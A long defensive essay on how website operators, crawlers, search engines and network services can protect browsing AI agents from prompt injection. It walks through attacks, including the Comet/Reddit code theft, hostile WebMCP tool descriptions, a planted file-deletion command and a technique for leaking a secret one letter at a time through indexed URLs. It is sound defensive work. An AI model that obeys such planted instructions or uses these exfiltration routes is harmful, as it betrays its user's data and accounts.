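Website operators already protect visitors from cross-site scripting, an attack that outsiders plant on a site's pages. The attacker submits code to the site, for example in a comment, and the site delivers it as part of the page. The visitor's browser runs the code with the site's authority, so the code can read what the visitor sees there or use the visitor's login. The browser's same-origin policy does not stop this, because the code comes from the site itself.

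Security engineers expect a website to prevent scripts submitted by users from running, mainly by escaping what users submit. A browser reads the character "<" as the start of markup, so the site replaces it with a short code that the browser displays as an ordinary "<". A script in a comment then appears as text and doesn't run.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In *Prompt injection is becoming the XSS of the web agent era*, Villa, Tan and their colleagues call the agent version of this attack "cross-site prompting". In both versions, an attacker uses a reputable site to target visitors who trust it. The site's operator also knows better than anyone downstream which parts of a page came from strangers. On these facts alone, operators would have as much reason to remove planted instructions as planted code.

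But escaping works on code because only a few characters can begin a piece of code in a web page, and browsers follow the same published rules, so a site can find and neutralise all of them. In ordinary language, no such characters mark the start of an instruction. "Send the receipt to this address" may be one customer's advice to another or an order to an agent, and no change of spelling would disable the order but preserve the advice. David C therefore counts cross-site scripting, but not prompt injection, among the flaws that engineers can fix by separating data from instructions. A site could delete the sentence, but someone would first have to judge what it means and guess how dozens of different models would react to it.

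Planted scripts and planted instructions to agents also tend to do damage in different places. A script planted on a forum normally threatens visitors' accounts on that forum, so an operator who blocks it protects the forum's own members. In the Comet demonstration, the planted comment was on Reddit, but the attacker was after a Perplexity account and a code in Gmail. To prevent that, Reddit would have had to protect accounts on other companies' services from the failings of Perplexity's agent.

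### How many sites use an optional defence

Escaping sometimes fails, so browsers offer sites a second protection. A site can send a Content Security Policy, a header that lists which scripts may run on its pages, and the browser blocks the rest. Each site has to write its own policy, so the share of sites that have one is a useful guide to how many operators would adopt an optional defence for agents.

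Web Almanac's *Security*, a chapter of an annual survey of the web, found a Content Security Policy on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier. About half of the policies require browsers to use encrypted connections, and about half control which sites may display the page in a frame. These are the most common uses, and neither blocks scripts. Among policies with a rule for scripts, 92% include `unsafe-inline`, a setting that allows code written directly into the page to run, and injected scripts often take that form. Browsers ignore the setting in some policies that also contain stronger rules, so not all of the 92% are weak.

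Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* gives similar figures for popular sites. In June 2026 the company found policies on 170,057 of 819,002 sites (21%), up from roughly 1,400 sites in 2016. About 47% of the policies contained `unsafe-inline`, a lower share than in the Web Almanac because Report URI also counted policies with no rule for scripts. A quarter of the sites with policies, or only 5% of all the sites, used nonces, which are one-time codes that let a browser recognise the site's own scripts. Report URI sells a service for monitoring these policies and gains from showing that they are weak, but the Web Almanac's figures support its conclusion.

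Operators often have a good reason to leave a content security policy weak. To remove `unsafe-inline` safely, they have to know about every script written into every page, including those that advertisers and other outside companies supply. If they miss one, part of the site stops working. *You Get What You Sample* (2026), a study of how to measure web security, still classes a policy as misconfigured if it has no rule for scripts or allows them from any source.

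A company with enough staff can adopt strict security policies across its services. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* says that cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payments to outside bug-finders in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, as Google moved its services to strict policies. That share could also have fallen because payments for other bugs rose, so the figures don't prove the policies caused all of the improvement.

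Defences spread much faster when someone other than the website operator switches them on. Report URI found that 44% of the sites it reached had adopted encryption designed to resist future quantum computers, because Cloudflare and Google had enabled it by default. Browser makers also introduced a protective default for SameSite, a cookie setting that limits when a browser sends a visitor's login along with a request from another site. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) cites a study of 500,000 sites in which only 18.94% had set a SameSite value themselves by March 2021. The number doing so grew more slowly after Chrome began applying a protective value by default, presumably because sites no longer had to do anything.

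These figures suggest that a defence for agents would reach most of the web only if it were built into forum software, shop software or the agents themselves. But the figures describe voluntary adoption, and a requirement might achieve more. Report URI notes that the payment card industry already requires merchants to authorise scripts and detect changes to them. However, that rule covers businesses that take card payments, which are much easier to identify and inspect than every site with a comment box.

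### Removing hidden text from other people's posts

The simplest measure is to remove text that agents can read and people can't. Khodayari and colleagues recorded how authors hid instructions in the displayed part of a page. In 2,397 cases the text had too little contrast with its background, in 1,860 another element covered it, in 1,802 it lay outside the visible area, and in 1,358 the letters were at most one pixel high. Many authors combined several of these methods.

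A forum can prevent most hidden instructions by accepting only plain text with a few kinds of formatting, which doesn't require judging what anyone has written. Commenters then cannot choose the colours, sizes and positions that hide an instruction. Forums that properly escape submitted code already have much of this protection.

Marketplaces and job boards that let customers design their own listings have a harder task. They could open each listing in a browser and measure the text, as Khodayari and colleagues did. The researchers' contrast test used a ratio of 4.5, a threshold from accessibility guidelines, so it would also flag pale grey captions on harmless pages. Some hidden text is useful. One of the injections was in an image description, which software reads aloud to blind visitors. Because those visitors need the descriptions, a site would have to check the wording rather than delete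 them all.

Since 2021, the code host GitHub has dealt with a related trick by showing a warning on files containing invisible characters that change the order in which text appears. The warning is for people who review code, and GitHub leaves the characters in place because languages such as Arabic and Hebrew need them. It is harder to tell how often platforms remove instructions aimed at agents. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues rechecked had disappeared, but some had been in job listings that expired or forms that changed, so moderators may not have been responsible.

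Removing hidden text does not stop instructions in plain view. It would probably also have missed the comment in the Comet demonstration, because any reader could click the spoiler tag to read it. But removing hidden text still has some value because it forces attackers to write openly, where readers can notice an attack and report it.

### Labelling what strangers wrote

Website operators can tell agents that a comment was written by a stranger, even when they cannot tell whether it is dangerous. The server already records which account submitted each passage, so labelling it does not require interpreting the text. Escaping any markup in comments protects the label, because it prevents a commenter from closing the labelled section and adding text outside it, which an agent might mistake for the operator's own.

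Prismata relies on informal labels that many pages already carry in their headings and in the names used in their code. *Prompt injection is becoming the XSS of the web agent era* points out that Prismata leaves fewer gaps on well-built sites. Operators can therefore help such defences by using clear headings and accessibility labels, which also help people who use screen readers.

A model may ignore such a label, as it may ignore the role labels in its input. The harness could still act on the label, for example by withholding the labelled passage from the model or disabling payments after the agent has read it.

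### Chrome's guidance on WebMCP

Google's Chrome developers have proposed a more formal kind of label, WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol), which lets a site offer agents a set of named tools. An agent buying a shirt could call a tool for adding items to the basket and give it the size and colour, instead of searching the page for the right button. Google has invited sites to join a public trial that starts with version 149 of the browser (Chrome, 2026).

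Two security guides appeared on 9 June 2026. In the one for websites, which it updated in September, Chrome (2026) asks developers to attach hints to their tools:

- `untrustedContentHint` marks a tool that returns users' posts or data from outside the site.
- `consequentialHint` marks a major or irreversible action, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first.
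- `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, which helps the agent decide when to ask for confirmation.

Other websites cannot see or use a site's tools unless the site's developer lists those websites in a setting called `exposedTo`. Chrome advises developers to list only sites they trust. A tool that only reads data can still reveal personal information, such as a customer's favourite products, and a tool for posting comments would let another site post in the user's name. Chrome also recommends limits on length, including 500 characters for a tool's description and 1,500 for each output, so that tools don't trigger the agents' own safeguards.

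Chrome's guide for agent developers (2026) describes two kinds of attack. In a malicious manifest, the site itself hides instructions in the names or descriptions of its tools. In a contaminated output, an honest site's tool returns text planted by someone else. Huang (2025), at Microsoft, had described both seven months earlier in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*. One of his examples is a weather tool with an instruction in its description for the agent to hand over the user's location.

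Chrome recommends that agents reject outputs above a set length, visit only sites relevant to the task and ask the user to confirm actions. It also recommends spotlighting, which means marking untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. A developer can wrap the text in tags, which adds few tokens, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in the text so that whatever follows appears to be outside the tags. Encoding the text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and symbols, prevents this but takes about a third more tokens. With either method, the model still reads a planted instruction and may follow it.

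Two further checks use separate models. A classifier scans tool descriptions and outputs for injections. If an output fails, the agent receives an error message instead. A critic compares the user's request with the agent's next tool call, usually without seeing the page, so it can detect a payment unrelated to the task.

| Risk | What Chrome asks of sites | What Chrome asks of agent developers |
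|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text in a tool's output | Set `untrustedContentHint` | Mark the text as data, scan it and withhold it if the scan finds an injection |
| A payment or other serious action | Set `consequentialHint` | Ask the user; assume that a tool changes something unless the site clearly states otherwise |
| Misuse involving other sites | Expose tools only to trusted sites | Keep the agent to sites relevant to the task |
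| Very long text | Keep descriptions and outputs short | Reject outputs above a limit |
| Instructions in a hostile site's tool descriptions | Nothing | Scan the descriptions and compare each call with the user's request |

The operator of a hostile site can use the hints to mislead agents, for example by putting `readOnlyHint` on a tool that spends money or leaving `untrustedContentHint` off one that returns planted text. The documentation for agent-browser, software that lets agents operate a browser, therefore says that a page's hints cannot override the agent's own controls. It adds that limiting an agent to certain sites does not guarantee that a page's descriptions of its tools are true.

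Chrome's advice is weaker on this point. It tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. But the site writes both, so if an agent relies on them to skip confirmation, an attacker can take away the user's chance to refuse.

A safer rule would let a site's hints make an agent more cautious, but not less cautious on their own. The agent can accept a warning that a site's content is untrusted, because an attacker gains little by adding one. It should accept a claim that a tool is harmless only if the agent's developer has another reason to trust the site.

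Honest sites may also leave the hints out. Search Engine Journal expects web and marketing staff, who don't usually think about security threats, to add many of these tools. Chrome's sample instruction for agents avoids this problem by classifying everything WebMCP returns as untrusted. An agent built that way hardly needs `untrustedContentHint` and is also protected on sites whose developers have never heard of the hint.

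### Confirming payments and account changes

Sites can do more when an agent tries to act on them. A payment company cannot see why a customer's agent is trying to send $5,000, but its server can refuse to send the money until the customer confirms. Ordinary code makes this check, so it works no matter what the agent has read or where. It also protects people whose agents have poor defences. The same check stops thieves with stolen passwords, so payment companies and shops already have a reason to pay for it.

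A request for confirmation has to reach the user by a route the agent cannot use. In the Comet attack, the code was sent by email, which the agent could read. A prompt in an app on the user's phone would have been safer, provided the agent had no access to the phone. The prompt should also state the amount and the recipient, because a user who expects to approve one purchase may otherwise approve a different one.

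WebMCP's draft specification includes a function, `requestUserInteraction()`, that lets a tool request the user's input while it runs. This could be convenient for routine questions. For a large payment, though, a site should not rely on an answer given in the browser unless it can be sure the answer did not come from the agent.

A site could ask for confirmation only for new recipients, large sums and changes to a password or email address, so that customers don't get used to clicking "yes" without reading. This would not prevent the theft of information, because an agent can read a message just by opening it, and a mail service cannot reasonably ask for confirmation each time.

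### Vetting advertisements

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists hostile sites, user reviews and third-party content in frames among the places where injections can appear. Advertisements often arrive in such frames. The site's operator usually rents out the space, and an advertising network chooses the advertisement as the page loads and sends it straight to the visitor's browser. The site's server may never hold the advertisement's text, and the same-origin policy stops the page from reading the frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some browser agents can read these frames, so an agent may see an advertisement that the site displaying it cannot inspect.

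The advertising network is in a better position than the website operator to check advertisements, because it deals with the advertiser and can examine each advertisement before anyone sees it. If the network uses an AI system for this, attackers can target that system too, as in the fake advertisement for military glasses that Unit 42 found. They can also submit a harmless version and change the page it links to after approval. Operators can choose networks that check for hidden instructions before and after approval, though a small site may have little choice.

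A site can also sandbox a frame, which restricts what the frame's content can do. The Web Almanac found that 22.7% of frames were sandboxed, and 98.5% of those still allowed scripts to run. A stricter sandbox would limit an advertisement's code, but an agent could still read the advertisement's text.

### Visitors that nobody invited

Most of these measures cost the operator money, while much of the benefit goes to the users and developers of agents. Many operators never invited agents to their sites. An agent's visit uses the site's server but may bring in no advertising income, because no person sees the page. If the agent's summary is good enough, its user may never visit the site.

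Many operators already pay to keep automated visitors out. The Web Almanac found bot protection services on 31.1% of sites, up from 26.5% a year earlier. A general duty to make pages safe for agents would require some operators to protect visitors they are paying to block.

The objection is weaker when the site runs the account that an agent misuses. A shop profits from its customers' orders and owes those customers some care, whether they order directly or through an agent. Requiring shops to confirm unusual payments would therefore be easier to justify than requiring every blog to search its comments for planted instructions.

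### The ethics of defensive injection

Some operators plant instructions of their own in their pages. They can argue that the page is theirs and that asking agents to stay away has failed, since AI agents do not consistently obey robots.txt. Blocking agents is also difficult, because an agent in a user's browser can look much like the user. Operators can add that a line of text is free and affects only software that follows instructions from untrusted pages, a fault its developer should have fixed. Some operators, such as researchers surveying people, also need to know that a person is answering, because a model's answers are of no use to them. Khodayari and colleagues cite earlier research on using injections to protect online surveys from ChatGPT.

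The main objection is that the instruction cannot distinguish a company copying the whole site from an assistant helping one person. A blind user who asks an agent to read the page aloud, or a job applicant who wants help with a form, could receive nonsense without knowing why, even though neither is copying the site.

Defensive injection may also fail to affect the companies it is aimed at. It has no effect on a program that only stores pages for later training, because no language model is reading the text at that point. When a model does read the page, the smallest models are the most likely to follow the injected instructions, so the defense may burden people with cheap or free agents more than the large AI companies that operators are angry with.

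The wording of an injection also matters morally. One injection in the collection contains an instruction for "LLM scrapers" to get lost and stop what they are doing. If an agent obeys, its user gets no answer but can still open the page. Another contains a request for all results as pictures made of typed characters, which spoils the user's work. A third, which the researchers class as an attack, contains an instruction to run a command that deletes files with full administrator rights. An agent with command-line access that obeyed could destroy the user's documents.

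An operator is entitled to refuse a visitor but not to damage the visitor's property or lie to the person who sent it. An instruction that openly asks an agent to leave is therefore much easier to justify than one that corrupts its answers. The "I AM A BOT" line falls between the two, because it affects only the application but can keep an applicant from getting a job.

If a website operator turns agents away by injecting instructions into a page, a well-defended agent will ignore the refusal, however polite it is. Operators need a way to refuse agents that an agent can respect without following instructions in the page's content.

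### Robots.txt and its successors

Website operators can already give agents instructions in robots.txt, which has a fixed grammar, unlike a sentence in a comment. An agent's harness can read the file with ordinary software and obey it without showing it to the model, so an attacker cannot use it to give the agent new orders. The format dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, standardised it as RFC 9309 in 2022.

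Compliance with a standard for crawlers is voluntary, though, and developers can argue that the standard does not cover an agent fetching one page for one person, because such an agent is more like a browser. Operators can enforce their restrictions by requiring a login or using bot protection, but these measures can also turn away human visitors.

Operators can use robots.txt to set which pages a visitor may access, but not how it may use the content afterwards, which many of them care about more. In one injection that Khodayari and colleagues found, an author states that their posts have a licence forbidding commercial use. Another, partly a joke, is an instruction to AI systems to stream a song billions of times rather than train on it. Operators have also invented their own header fields for such messages, including X-AI-License. Khodayari and colleagues ask whether RFC 9309 is sufficient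 or whether the web needs something more expressive.

The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025 to develop such a standard. Its drafts describe a small vocabulary for stating whether AI developers may use a site's content, for example to train models. Site operators could put the statement in robots.txt or in an HTTP header. This would address the complaint about what robots.txt can express, but compliance would still be voluntary. To be effective, the statement would need cooperation from agent developers, technical barriers or a legal right to exclude agents.

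A standard way for websites to refuse scrapers could make attacks on agents easier to recognise, though it would not prevent them. If fewer operators hid instructions to keep scrapers away, a larger share of the hidden instructions that filters catch would be real attacks.

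## What crawlers and search indexes can do

A website operator sees only its own pages, while a company that runs a crawler fetches pages from millions of sites and can notice the same planted instruction on a thousand of them. Google has used its crawler for years to find hijacked websites. But finding an attack protects no one unless the crawler's owner passes the findings to someone who can act on them or uses them in its own search engine or agent.

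### Google's scan of Common Crawl

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published on 23 April, shows how such a search works. Google's threat intelligence staff used Common Crawl, the archive that Khodayari and colleagues also searched. Each monthly edition holds two to three billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums. The search had three stages:

1. Software looked for familiar wording, such as "if you are an AI".
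2. Google's Gemini model read the matches, classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether it belonged to the document or looked out of place.
3. People checked the results.

The later stages were necessary because most matches were harmless quotations, a problem Khodayari and colleagues also encountered. An order to ignore previous instructions fits in an article about prompt injection but would be out of place in a shoe advertisement.

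Google sorted the injections into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious instructions. One prank told AI assistants to change their tone. One deterrent lured AI readers to a page that streams endless text, apparently to waste their resources. The malicious instructions included a few attempts to steal data and several commands to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

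Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and reports "a relative increase of 32%" in the malicious group between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the number of malicious injections in either month, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also doesn't say whether it counted pages or sites, or whether it allowed for differences in size between editions. A single operator who added one line to thousands of pages could account for much of the increase. The figure is weak evidence of how fast attacks are growing, though Google gives two reasons to expect growth. Agents can now do more, which makes them better targets, and attackers can automate their work.

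### Why most alarms would be false

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 pages per million. Suppose a detector catches 99% of affected pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million pages, it would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 0.8% of the flagged pages would contain injections.

On two billion pages, the detector would raise about two million alarms. At a minute each, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to check them. Catching the last 1% of affected pages would barely change the share of alarms that are false, because the false alarms come from the huge number of harmless pages. Even if the phrase search missed most injections and the true rate were ten times higher, about 93% of the alarms would still be false.

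A second check helps if it uses different evidence. The table assumes this check keeps 95% of the real alarms. The error rates are invented, except those for the phrase list.

| Method | Real alarms per million pages | False alarms per million pages | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 7.9 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Detector, then a check that dismisses 90% of false alarms | 7.5 | 100 | 7% |
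| Detector, then a check that dismisses 99% of false alarms | 7.5 | 10 | 43% |
| Phrase list, then a detector that wrongly flags 20% of harmless matches | 7.9 | 1.8 | 81% |

The last row starts with only the pages that match phrases used by Khodayari and colleagues. The phrases matched 20,350 pages, 48% of which contained real injections. That is about 9 false matches per million pages searched, less than a hundredth of the imaginary detector's 1,000. But the row leaves out any attack that doesn't use those phrases. The table also gives the detector a much higher error rate on the remaining harmless pages, which are the hardest to judge because many of them quote real injections word for word.

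If the second check is a language model, an attacker can try to deceive it, just as they can with a guard model. For example, the attacker could present a hostile page as a security tutorial.

Labelling similar matches as a group, as Khodayari and colleagues did, also reduces the work. Because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, they could label thousands of cases with a few decisions. But a wrong decision would also apply to the whole group, and grouping saves little work on rare text. Of the 363 templates, 144 appeared only once, and an attack written for a particular kind of victim would probably be among the rare ones.

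A correctly flagged page is not always dangerous. The 8 pages per million include defensive injections, pranks and demands for nonsense, so a crawler's owner still has to decide which pages deserve a response.

### Warning the operator

Google has long warned the owners of hijacked websites, and its records are the best guide to what warnings can achieve. Li, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Remedying Web Hijacking*, studied 760,935 hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Attackers had used the sites to spread malware, run scams or manipulate search results.

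Owners cleaned up 59.5% of the hijacked sites by the end of the study, but only 6.6% within a day and 27.9% within two weeks. The sites still infected at the end had been infected for a median of four months. Whether owners cleaned up their sites depended heavily on how Google warned them.

| Warning | Share of sites cleaned up |
|---|---|
| Label in search results only | 43.4% |
| Browser warning, search label and email to the domain's registered contact | 54.6% |
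| Direct message to owners registered with Google, scams and search manipulation | 76.8% |
| Direct message to owners registered with Google, malware | 82.4% |

Every owner received some form of warning, so the study has no unwarned group for comparison. Owners who register with Google's service for webmasters may also be more capable than others. To check this, Li and colleagues looked at registered owners who had not received a direct message. After two weeks, those owners had cleaned up 24.5% of the sites with scams or search manipulation, compared with 21.0% for unregistered owners. This 3.5-point gap is much smaller than the 15 to 20 percentage points that the messages themselves appeared to add.

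The larger obstacle was reaching owners, because the owner had registered before the attack in only 22% of the scam and search cases and 32% of the malware cases. Many owners who responded left the underlying weakness in place, and more than 12% of the cleaned sites were compromised again within 30 days. Owners of popular sites acted faster, and those of small sites, which made up most of the victims, took longest.

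Owners of hijacked sites generally want the attacker's code removed, unlike the owners of most sites with injections. Operators themselves wrote about four in five of the injections in Common Crawl, and they would learn nothing new from a warning that a page contains hidden instructions. A warning is more useful to a job board or forum that carries someone else's text. Third parties had supplied the injections on roughly a hundred of the 285 affected hosts, few enough for a crawler's owner to contact each one. Each message should quote the exact passage and give its location in the page, since many of the owners Google warned asked for more detail about what it had found.

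### Demoting or removing pages

A search engine can also act without the website operator's help, by ranking a page lower or leaving it out of results. This would have helped against the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found, which relied on searches to attract visitors. It doesn't protect an agent that reaches a hostile page through a link in an email, or because its user already has the page open, as in the Comet demonstration.

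Automatic removal would be a serious mistake at the error rates above, since the search engine would delist about 126 harmless pages for every affected one. Many of those harmless pages would be articles that teach people about injection. The search engine would need human review first, or at least a way for operators to appeal, as Google's process for hijacked sites had. Li and colleagues report that about 80% of the operators who appealed had cleaned their sites by the first attempt, while the rest needed several rounds.

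Google's warnings could reduce a hijacked site's traffic and sometimes its search ranking. Some owners asked for a week's notice before a warning appeared, which would have left visitors exposed for that week. Injections create a further conflict of interest, because companies such as Google run both a search index and AI agents. If Google demoted every page that tried to turn agents away, it would be using search to punish publishers for resisting its other products. It could avoid this by demoting only pages with harmful instructions, such as orders to pay money or delete files.

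A milder option is to keep the page in the index but remove the hidden passage from the copy that agents receive. The website operator then keeps its human visitors, and an agent misses only one paragraph if the passage turns out to be harmless.

### Sharing templates with developers

Developers can also use crawl data to see which injections people plant on real websites. Khodayari and colleagues have published the text of more than 15,000 injections, labelled by purpose, target and other features. They removed addresses and site names from the public version so that nobody could use it to single out the sites, and they vet researchers who want the full version. Developers can test each new model against the public collection before release at little cost.

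Such a collection is better for testing than for training. Much of it repeats the same few tricks, and the PIPETTE experiment found that training on a larger set of similar attacks could leave an agent weaker against new ones. Attackers can also read a public list and avoid its wording. Passing a test built from the collection would show that an agent resists crude attacks, but it may not show that the agent resists the most advanced ones, which Google's scan suggests have yet to spread on the open web.

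The pages that reviewers rejected may be just as valuable. Khodayari and colleagues found more than 10,000 pages that matched a phrase but contained no working injection. A guard model that can tell these pages from real attacks would raise far fewer false alarms for users who read about computer security.

### Opening only addresses that are already public

An index can also stop some thefts without anyone recognising an injection. In one such theft, the agent puts stolen data into a web address and sends the data to the attacker's server by opening that address. The user may see nothing, since the agent can make the request in the background while loading an image.

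OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many reputable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can route a request through one of them. A strict list would also cause so many warnings that users would learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks the exact address:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records addresses that it finds on the public web.
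2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, software looks for that address in the crawler's records.
3. If it is there, the agent opens it. The address existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's private data.
4. If it is missing, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

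If an agent follows an attacker's instruction to build an address from a user's email and a one-time code, the new address will not be in the index. Checking the index therefore works even if the model has been completely fooled, and false positives in injection detection don't affect it. This check is one part of OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard, which also covers navigations and bookmarks in Atlas.

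The check has a gap, which OpenAI acknowledges in a technical paper. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a security researcher who reported the original leak in 2023, describes how an attacker can exploit it. The attacker uses a site with 36 pages already in the index and assigns one to each letter and digit. The agent then spells out a secret by opening the matching public pages in order. A six-digit code takes six visits, or two if the attacker uses 1,000 pages, one for every three-digit group. The check therefore limits how much data can leave with each request, which protects a long document much better than a short code.

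The researcher suggests that developers stop an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, or give it a stored copy the second time. That would disrupt the simplest version of the attack, since most secrets repeat a character, but an attacker with more pages could use a different set of pages for each position in the secret.

Data can also leave by other routes. In the Comet attack, the agent posted the stolen code in a reply on a public Reddit page, so a check on addresses alone would have let it through. OpenAI says the check does not make a page's content trustworthy or stop a site from deceiving the user.

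Harmless addresses can also fail the check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car search whose address includes "London" because the user lives there. The link is useful but reveals where the user lives, so only the user can decide whether to open it. If a site asks OpenAI not to catalogue it, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to it, so an operator who refuses the crawler makes the site slightly harder to reach through ChatGPT.

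There is little evidence on how much the check contributes. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether planted text could make an agent leak a secret. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model that the researchers accessed directly, without the surrounding product, leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials. The researchers could not see inside ChatGPT, so they do not say which safeguard made the difference. If the trials were independent, zero leaks in 48 is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. Even so, developers who build an agent on a model without the surrounding product should not assume that it has the product's protection.

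Other developers have chosen stricter limits. Willison (2026) describes an attack that extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic responded by stopping its page-fetching tool from following links inside the pages it had fetched. This restriction needs no index, so it suits a small developer without a crawler, but it makes an agent much less useful for research. OpenAI has also introduced a Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests for users willing to give up some features for more safety.

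### What a crawl misses

Agents do much of their riskiest work in mailboxes and private accounts, which public crawlers cannot reach. Google left social media to a separate study for the same reason. The companies that run those services would have to do the searching, and searching private mail raises privacy problems that searching a blog does not.

Crawlers can also miss short-lived injections. A crawler that visits a page once a month has about a one in thirty chance of seeing an injection that stays up for one day. An attacker who posts a comment, robs a few users and then deletes the comment may never appear in the data. Khodayari and colleagues traced long-lived injections in the Internet Archive, but a search on one date is far more likely to catch injections that stay up for years, so their findings are little help in estimating how many others come and go between visits.

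An agent that works from screenshots can also read words inside images, which both searches would miss. A crawler could extract those words with text-recognition software, but this would take much more computation per page.

Cloaking is harder to fix because the attacker chooses what the crawler sees. A site can recognise a visitor by its software's declared name, its network address or its browser's behaviour. Well-run crawlers identify themselves so that operators can refuse them, but this also lets an attacker know when to serve the harmless version. Khodayari and colleagues mention cloaking aimed at particular AI agents only as a possibility. However, researchers have already published defences that change or hide a site's content when an AI scraper visits, and the same methods of recognising an agent would work for an attacker. Khodayari and colleagues describe these defences as recent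 and not yet widely adopted.

Older attacks on websites show how well cloaking can work. Some of the hijackers that Li and colleagues studied redirected certain visitors to another site. Owners cleaned up only 12% of these redirection cases within 60 days, but took just 27 days to fix half of the cases confined to a single directory. One likely reason is that the attackers hid the redirection from the owners, who saw nothing wrong when they visited their own sites.

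A crawler's owner can fetch a page twice, once openly as a crawler and once posing as an agent, and compare the results. But legitimate pages also change between visits, as advertisements rotate and listings expire. When an injection was missing on a second visit, Khodayari and colleagues could not tell from that alone whether the operator had removed it or was showing automated visitors different content, so they had to reload pages in an ordinary browser and check by hand.

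For tasks that only require reading, a developer can give the agent the crawler's stored copy of a page instead of the live page. The agent then reads the same text that the crawler's owner scanned, so the site cannot send it anything different. But the copy may be out of date, and the agent cannot use it to book a table or check an account.

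## What security services and network operators can do

A web page reaches an agent through companies that neither wrote the page nor built the agent. These companies, often called "the network", have different clients and can read different data, so a duty that suits one may be impossible for another.

### Who can read the page

Because the traffic it carries is encrypted, an ordinary internet provider can see which server a customer's device connects to, usually the site's name, and how much data passes between them, but not the page. It could block all of Reddit but could not find one comment there. Providers were well placed to spot infected home computers because those computers produced unusual traffic. But in the Comet attack, the stolen code was sent out in a Reddit reply, which the user's provider could not have distinguished from any other visit to the site.

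A content delivery network can read the page because the website operator lets it decrypt visitors' connections. Traffic that goes through such intermediaries is not encrypted from end to end (Sheffer, 2026). An employer can use a gateway to decrypt its staff's traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The gateway can check a page before an agent in an employee's browser reads it, as well as what the agent sends out. It does not cover an agent that runs on the agent developer's servers, because that agent fetches pages over the developer's connection.

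| Service | Client | What it can read | What it could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | The subscriber | Destination and volume of traffic | A whole site |
| Content delivery network or site firewall | The website operator | The site's pages and visitors' requests | A passage, a page or a visitor |
| Company gateway | The deployer | Pages and requests that it decrypts | A page before the agent reads it; data leaving the company |
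| Reputation service | The browser maker or agent developer | Addresses, and in some products page content | A listed address |

A content delivery network can inspect pages that a crawler might not see, including those behind a login. It delivers the actual response that an agent receives, so a site cannot hide an injection from it by cloaking. But the network works for the website operator, and operators wrote about four in five of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Deleting those would mean editing customers' pages against their wishes. A forum would probably welcome help removing text that strangers had hidden in its pages, but a fraudster would choose a delivery network that didn't scan for injections, or do without one.

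### Site reputation

Reputation services try to keep visitors away from dangerous addresses. Microsoft's SmartScreen, built into the Edge browser, checks sites against a changing list of reported phishing and malware sites. Microsoft says it also analyses pages for suspicious features. Google Safe Browsing does similar work on more than five billion devices, according to Google (2024).

These services have to be fast. Google found that most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, but Chrome used to update its stored list only every 30 to 60 minutes. Even if Google had listed a ten-minute site the moment it appeared, only between a sixth and a third of browsers would have received the update before the site vanished. Chrome therefore began checking a list on Google's server. Google's *Real Time Mode* describes the current procedure, to which Chrome adds a privacy relay:

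1. The browser converts the address into a hash, a fixed-length code computed from it, and looks for the hash in a stored list of sites that are probably harmless.
2. If the hash is there, the browser checks only the threat lists stored on the device.
3. If it is not, Chrome encrypts the first part of the hash and sends it to a relay operated by Fastly, a content delivery company.
4. Fastly removes the user's network address and forwards the request to Google, which decrypts it and checks the latest list.

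This helps most when an attacker sets up a new site to deceive people. The fake DeBank site that Zscaler found is close to ordinary phishing, so a reputation service might well list it. The fake Python documentation needed time to climb the search rankings, which would also have given a service time to find it. The Reddit comment is much harder to catch, because Reddit is presumably on the list of probably harmless sites, whose pages would get only the lighter check.

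Eric Lawrence, a SmartScreen engineer, thinks services should block known bad sites for agents as they do for people. But he calls this "wildly insufficient" because the number of bad sites "grows by the second" and a service would probably not recognise one that plants injections. He explains in text/plain that allowing only good sites would not work either, because nobody has a list of them. SmartScreen's closest equivalent is a "Top traffic" list of busy sites that are unlikely to host phishing, malware or technical-support scams, but many such sites carry comments and advertisements from strangers.

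A malicious advertisement is sometimes easier to block than a malicious comment. Microsoft's *URL reputation demonstrations* include a harmless page with a malicious advertisement. A browser usually fetches an advertisement from a separate address, which a security service can block without blocking the rest of the page. A comment usually comes from the same address as the page around it, so the service can't block the comment without blocking the page too.

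Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes how an experimental agent in Edge used site lists. The agent could visit only a curated set of sites unless the user approved another. SmartScreen blocked known scams, and the agent could not click past its warning page, although a person sometimes can. Microsoft kept a separate list of sites unsafe for the agent to read. It could update that list within hours and SmartScreen's blocks within minutes.

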